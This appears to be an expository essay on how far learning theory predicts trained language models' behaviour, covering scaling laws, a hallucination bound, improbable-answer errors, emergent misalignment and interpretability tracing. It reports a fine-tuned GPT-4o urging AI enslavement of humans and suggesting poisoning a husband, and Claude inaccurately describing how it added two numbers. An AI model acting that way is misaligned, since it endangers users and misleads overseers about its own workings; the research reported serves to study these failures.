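The last objection is that AI systems will understand themselves before people do. Simon and colleagues expect human experts to remain involved, but they could be wrong. Their better reply is that people who want to oversee AI systems need a theory they can understand. An AI system might discover a theory that makes accurate predictions but that nobody can understand, and the trained model would be as opaque to us as before.

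### The local learning coefficient

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, another attempt at a mathematical account of learning. Simon and colleagues think it shares their goal but uses different tools. They say its supporters want to understand training as a series of sudden changes that depend on the geometry of the loss. One of the theory's central quantities, the local learning coefficient, is useful here because it describes a single trained model.

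The local learning coefficient, λ, describes the region of weight settings near the trained weights whose loss is higher by at most a small amount ε. As ε gets smaller, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ.

If the loss depends on one weight as w², the region stretches from −√ε to √ε, so λ is 1/2. If it depends on the weight as w⁴, the loss is much flatter near its minimum and λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first region by a factor of 100 but the second by only a factor of 10. When the loss curves upwards in every direction, as w² does, each weight adds 1/2 to the coefficient. The earlier two-weight model, which had to satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, has a coefficient of only 1/2 because its weights can move along a line without changing the loss. The coefficient measures roughly how many independent constraints the data put on the weights, which can be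 far fewer than the number of weights.

The coefficient λ is related to the length of a model's description, because specifying a region that takes up a fraction ε^λ of the nearby settings requires λ log₂(1/ε) bits. If ε is 0.001, a coefficient of 100 corresponds to about 1,000 bits and a coefficient of 1,000 to about 10,000. A model with a low coefficient is simple in much the same sense as a model that compresses well.

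Two models from the same learning method can have different coefficients, so the coefficient can distinguish models that get the same guarantee from a generalisation bound for the whole class. The theory defines the coefficient and how to interpret it, but nobody can calculate it for a large network from the learning method alone. Researchers need the trained model first, and they estimate the coefficient by varying the weights near their trained values and recording how much the loss rises.

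A single number also doesn't show what the model has learned. Two classifiers could have the same coefficient even if one recognises cats by nearby sofas and the other by their collars. If the researcher measured the coefficient at many points during training, an abrupt change would suggest that the network had begun to work differently. She would have to look inside the network, or test it on altered photographs, to find out what had changed.

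## What theory predicts about deployed language models

Anyone who knows that a deployed language model learned to predict the next token, and roughly what text it learned from, can predict some of its behaviour. These predictions work best for averages over many answers. Nobody can solve such a model exactly, as Saxe and colleagues did for deep linear networks.

### Scaling laws

A language model's average loss on new text is the easiest thing to predict. In 2022, the DeepMind team that built the Chinchilla model described it with the formula

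L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and text, because nothing can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. If α is 0.3, for example, making the model ten times larger halves the term A/N^α. Engineers train a series of small models, choose the five constants that best fit the results, and use the formula to predict the loss of a much larger model before they pay to train it.

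Researchers found this scaling law by measuring models, not by deriving it from the architecture and the update rule. Simon and colleagues still list predicting scaling laws as an open problem for learning mechanics.

People who use a language model care about what it can do, and average loss is only a rough guide to that. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum that requires carrying a digit. If training raises the model's probability for these answers from 1% to 90%, its loss on them falls by 6.5 bits, but its average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.00065 bits. A slight improvement in predicting punctuation could have the same effect on the average.

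Models with the same loss tend to get similar scores on tests of particular tasks, and some researchers have found that these scores rise in a straight line after a suitable transformation of the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) followed such a line closely. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend at all, or stayed low and then jumped.

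Some jumps in performance come from how researchers score the task. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, it solves the whole problem with probability p^10. This is 0.1% when p is 0.5 and 35% when p is 0.9, so a steady improvement in each step looks like a sudden new ability. But Lourie and colleagues cite other work in which the jumps remained regardless of the scoring method.

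The text used to measure the loss also matters. When Lourie and colleagues compared two sets of training text using a test of conversational questions, which set seemed better depended on whether they measured the loss on web text or computer code. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one research group's experiments but followed a clean line in another's, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues took their data from only two projects, and they acknowledge that better methods may make such predictions reliable.

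Forecasts have improved since then. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network to predict a language model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula, and it worked for model families that were not in its training data. These forecasts are useful to engineers, but they do little to support the claim that theory explains trained models, because they come from a second opaque model. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) instead uses a simple formula to predict performance from the computing power used in training and the amount of context in the prompt. It tests the formula on versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B that can read longer prompts.

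All these forecasts concern averages. Someone who correctly predicted that a model would score 80% on a test would still not know which questions it would get wrong. The PolyPythias models showed how much equally accurate models can disagree about individual questions.

### A lower bound on false statements

When a language model lacks a fact, it often makes one up, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a model must hallucinate at least some fraction of the time. The theorem applies to base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the further training that turns them into assistants.

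The proof turns a model that writes sentences into a classifier that labels them true or false. We start with a set of plausible sentences, of which |V| are true and |E| are false, and assume that the training text contains only true ones. Half of the classifier's test examples are true sentences from the same source as the training text, and the other half are false sentences picked at random. The classifier labels a sentence true if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.

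The model writes each false sentence that the classifier accepts with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false sentences. So if the classifier accepts 10% of the false sentences, the model writes false sentences more than 10% of the time.

The classifier can also reject true sentences. Suppose the rejected ones make up 20% of what the source produces, so the accepted sentences make up the other 80%. If the model is calibrated, in the sense that it also gives the accepted sentences a total probability of 80%, it must give the remaining 20% to sentences that the classifier rejects. Each of these has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the true ones among them have at most |V|/|E| in total. The rest of the 20% goes to false sentences. Putting the two cases together gives

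rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 appears because each kind of sentence makes up only half of the test. The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted sentences and the total probability the source gives to them.

Suppose the source contains only sentences giving the birthdays of 100 people, and mentions each person equally often. There are 100 true sentences and 36,400 false ones. The model has learned 80 of the birthdays but has no information about the other 20, so it spreads the 1% probability for each of those people evenly over 365 dates. The classifier accepts the 80 true sentences that the model knows and rejects everything else. It therefore misclassifies 20% of the true sentences and none of the false ones, an average error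 rate of 10%. Since δ is zero, the model must make false statements at least 19.7% of the time. The actual rate is 19.9% rather than 20% because the model occasionally guesses a birthday correctly.

The model could avoid these errors by never mentioning the 20 people. It would then give the accepted sentences a probability of 100% instead of 80%, so δ would be 0.2 and the bound would no longer require any errors. But ordinary training should make δ small, because if a model gives the accepted sentences too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would lower its loss.

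Nobody knows what proportion of birthdays is missing from the training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate it from the fraction of examples that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many people come up only once in the text, there are probably many others who could have come up but didn't. Suppose the text contains a million sentences about birthdays, and 20% are about people it mentions only once. The theorem guarantees, with 99% probability, that a calibrated model gets at least 7.7% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million sentences, the figure is 18%.

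This lower bound on the error rate holds for any training algorithm and architecture, so a researcher can use it without knowing anything about the network. But it only applies to the average over a kind of question. A researcher who knows that someone's birthday is missing from the training text can predict that the model will probably get it wrong, but not which wrong date it will give. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

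The argument gives a more specific prediction if the architecture is very limited. A trigram model, a kind of language model common in the 1980s and 1990s, chooses each word using only the previous two. If it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", it can use only "out of" in both cases, so it is as likely to write "her mind" for the man as for the woman. If "her mind" and "his mind" are the only plausible endings, it must be wrong at least half the time, averaged over the two sentences. We can know this about any trigram model without inspecting it. A modern language model can use the whole sentence, so its architecture does not force it to make this mistake.

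The bound is informative only for groups of similar questions, such as those about birthdays, that have many more wrong answers than right ones. For questions of different kinds, the term |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Including even one yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer, makes this term at least 1 and the bound vacuous. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions.

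The bound is also compatible with a program that never hallucinates, although some people have claimed it shows that hallucination is unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues describe such a program, which uses a calculator and a list of known answers and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would have a large δ. They also report measurements in which GPT-4 was well calibrated as a base model and less so after further training, so the theorem may not apply to the assistants that people use.

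Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants still hallucinate because of how developers test them. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will score at least as well as one that admits ignorance. They suggest telling models to answer only if they are, say, more than 90% confident, and deducting nine points for a mistake. Their explanation is plausible, but it is a claim about incentives, and the theorem does not support it. Researchers could test it by training assistants under both scoring rules and comparing how often they hallucinate.

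### Improbable answers

The training objective can also suggest which questions will be difficult for a model. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) compare this to how biologists study animals. Some birds bury thousands of seeds and have to find them months later, so we would expect them to have good spatial memories, and they do. Language models learn to predict words in text from the internet. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that a model would do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, better when the correct answer was a probable piece of text, and somewhat better when the question was.

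Their argument for the effect of probable answers uses Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

How common a sentence is can affect a model's answer even when it decodes a simple cipher. It shouldn't, since only one sentence fits the coded message, but the model's estimate of how well each sentence fits is never perfect. Suppose the model gives the coded message a probability of 0.9 if the correct sentence is an odd one, and 0.001 if it is a similar, more ordinary sentence. If the ordinary sentence is 10,000 times more common, multiplying each probability by how common the sentence is gives the ordinary sentence a score about 11 times higher, and the model gives the wrong answer.

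McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a person could do by following a simple rule. They took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words in each to make a less probable version, then shuffled that version's words into nonsense to make a third. The replacement words had the same number of letters and tokens as the originals, so length could not explain the results.

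The cipher results came from rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and is common in online forums. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. When it reversed a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones. It translated English correctly 42% of the time into the usual form of Pig Latin and 23% of the time into a rare variant. The probability of the input mattered less. GPT-4 encoded 21% of probable sentences and 11% of improbable ones correctly in rot-13, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

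People would probably also make more mistakes with shuffled nonsense, so those results alone don't prove that next-word prediction is the cause. The comparisons between tasks are harder to explain without it. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it failed to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31. The two calculations are about equally difficult, but only the first is common on the internet.

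This is a success for theory, because McCoy and colleagues reasoned from the training objective to weaknesses in commercial models without inspecting their weights. But their predictions cover only types of behaviour. They predicted which tasks would be harder, but they had to measure how much harder, and the differences above range from 10 to 44 percentage points. They also could not have predicted a particular mistake. For example, GPT-4 decoded one message, written with an unusual shift of 12 letters, as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The actual message was about something that was not exactly planned from the beginning.

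Later models also learn from other objectives. OpenAI trained its 2024 model o1 to work through problems step by step before answering, and rewarded it for solving them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1. The preview did much better than the earlier models, but its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more reasoning tokens before giving improbable answers.

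In initial tests, o1 seemed to do equally well on common and rare tasks, but it was so accurate that the tests may have been too easy to reveal a difference. When McCoy and colleagues made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 sorted them better into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters, but used far more reasoning tokens.

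McCoy and colleagues regard these results as consistent with their approach, since o1 learned both to predict text and to reason. That is fair, but the approach predicts less for a model trained to do both. Before the tests, they thought that reasoning training might remove the effect, or that it might remain because o1 probably still learned to predict text. When two objectives favor different results, a theory would need to include how strong each one is. The percentages for these models are also too old to be a guide to how well current models would do, although the direction of the effect may have persisted.

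### Insecure code and its unexpected effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), it also wrote that AIs should enslave humans, praised the Nazis, and, when a user said she was tired of her husband, suggested baking him muffins containing antifreeze. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

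The model gave such answers to eight selected questions 20% of the time, and to a larger set of 48 about 6% of the time. The original GPT-4o almost never did. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, nor did fine-tuning on insecure code when the request presented it as educational. The flaws in the code alone therefore do not explain the change.

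Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. The fine-tuned model had rated its own code 15 out of 100 for security and its alignment with human values 40 out of 100, so they asked it about other things. Before publishing, they surveyed AI safety researchers, as The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reported. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the result.

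Existing theory gave the experts little basis for a prediction. A generalisation bound for the fine-tuned model would have covered new requests for code from the same source, but not questions on other subjects, such as husbands. Scaling laws describe the loss on ordinary text. The fine-tuning objective rewards the model for writing insecure code, and a model that did so but was otherwise unchanged would satisfy it.

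*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* shows that such narrowly changed models exist and describes how to train one by penalising changes to the model's other predictions. It also compares the narrow solution with the general one, in which the model becomes broadly malicious, and finds that the general solution reaches a lower loss and is less sensitive to small disturbances. This preference for the general solution is an implicit bias, like the preference for small norms in the model with two weights, so a sufficiently good theory of implicit bias might have predicted emergent misalignment. The theory would have needed a measure of simplicity by which general malice is simpler than bad coding, and the evidence that it is simpler came from comparing trained models.

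Another explanation starts from the model's knowledge of characters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about topics like health, law and car maintenance. They compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into many separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The most important was active in all the misaligned models they examined and seemed to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

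In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents from a training collection for the origins of persona features. The documents most closely connected with these features contained stories about villains and domination.

With hindsight, this explanation fits the training objective. Knowing what sort of person is writing a text helps to predict its next word. Someone who quietly puts security flaws into code may be malicious, whereas someone who does so for a course on security probably isn't. But an expert could have used the same reasoning to predict that the model would start to imitate a careless programmer. Both outcomes are consistent with the objective, so it took an experiment to find out which would happen.

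Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the character-based explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They recorded several models' internal representations of 822 prompts, then fine-tuned each model on insecure code or bad advice. The closer a prompt's original representation was to the average representation of the fine-tuning data, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. They found no such relationship when they instead prompted a model to play an evil character.

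They also rewrote the fine-tuning data in a different format while keeping the content, for example by turning medical advice into computer code. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average, which is surprising if the model learns only that the writer is malicious. Still, the two explanations may be partly compatible. Fine-tuning could strengthen a malicious character that mostly appears in response to prompts like those in the fine-tuning data.

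Li and colleagues show that emergent misalignment is partly predictable before fine-tuning, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. However, both predictions require measurements from inside an already trained model, so they do not come from theory alone. They also apply more to types of prompt than to single answers. Li and colleagues compared groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the correlation from the network layer where it was strongest, so the relationship for a single prompt is probably weaker.

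The effect is less uniform than the first reports suggested. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed at first to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on insecure code and obtained misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. Educational versions of the code gave a higher rate, 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues had found with GPT-4o. An explanation that relies on what the data imply about the writer has to account for that as well. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says it is still an open question why such narrow data have such broad effects.

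### Tracing an addition

Inspection can reveal things that no theory has predicted. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a simplified copy of the model with parts that are easier to interpret, then tracked how those parts influenced one another as it worked out the answer.

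Researchers found that Claude adds 36 and 59 using two calculations that run in parallel. One estimates that the sum is in the low nineties, and the other works out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

Nobody could have worked out the two calculations from the training objective, which rewards the answer 95 however the model reaches it. The objective does make the false description less surprising, because text on the internet contains many explanations of how to carry a digit and presumably none of how Claude adds.

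*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. The school method of addition is behaviourally faithful wherever Claude adds correctly, but it isn't explanatorily faithful because Claude uses different steps. The formula that predicts the pictures image generators produce is also only behaviourally faithful.

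Inspection also has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The simplified copy leaves out part of the original's computation, and the method does not explain what determines which earlier tokens the model attends to. Each successful trace covers only one prompt, so researchers need further tests to find out whether the model adds other numbers the same way.

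In a more recent example of inspection, Nadaf studied emergent misalignment by giving a model the same answers twice, first with an instruction that described the speaker as reckless, then with one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the model's internal activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The differences lay along similar directions in four unrelated subjects, including code, before any fine-tuning on bad data.

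Nadaf then tested whether these directions mattered. After fine-tuning on bad data, the model normally gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf removed the directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, the rate was zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions made no difference. When Nadaf added the directions to the original model without fine-tuning it, the model gave misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. No theorem about the learning method lets researchers control a particular model in this way.

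However, removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data, so Nadaf may have blocked learning from that data altogether instead of separating the broad effect from the narrow one. Editing the weights after fine-tuning did not remove the misalignment. All the results come from a single model, and Nadaf does not establish how the directions arose.

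Findings of this kind may not carry over to other models, even when they start from the same weights. Li and colleagues identified the direction associated with misalignment in a model fine-tuned on insecure code, then removed it from a copy of the same original model that had been fine-tuned on bad medical advice. This made the medical model more misaligned, whereas removing the direction they had found in the medical model itself made it less misaligned.

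A network's methods may also be too complex for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for the assumption that people can understand them, and say that the search for mechanisms is hopeless without it. They present it as a conjecture about networks that generalise. The two ways of adding on a clock support it, but both came from small networks with a single task. If networks' features are as hard to translate as Batterman and Woodward suspect, researchers could trace every step of a model's computation and still not understand its answer.
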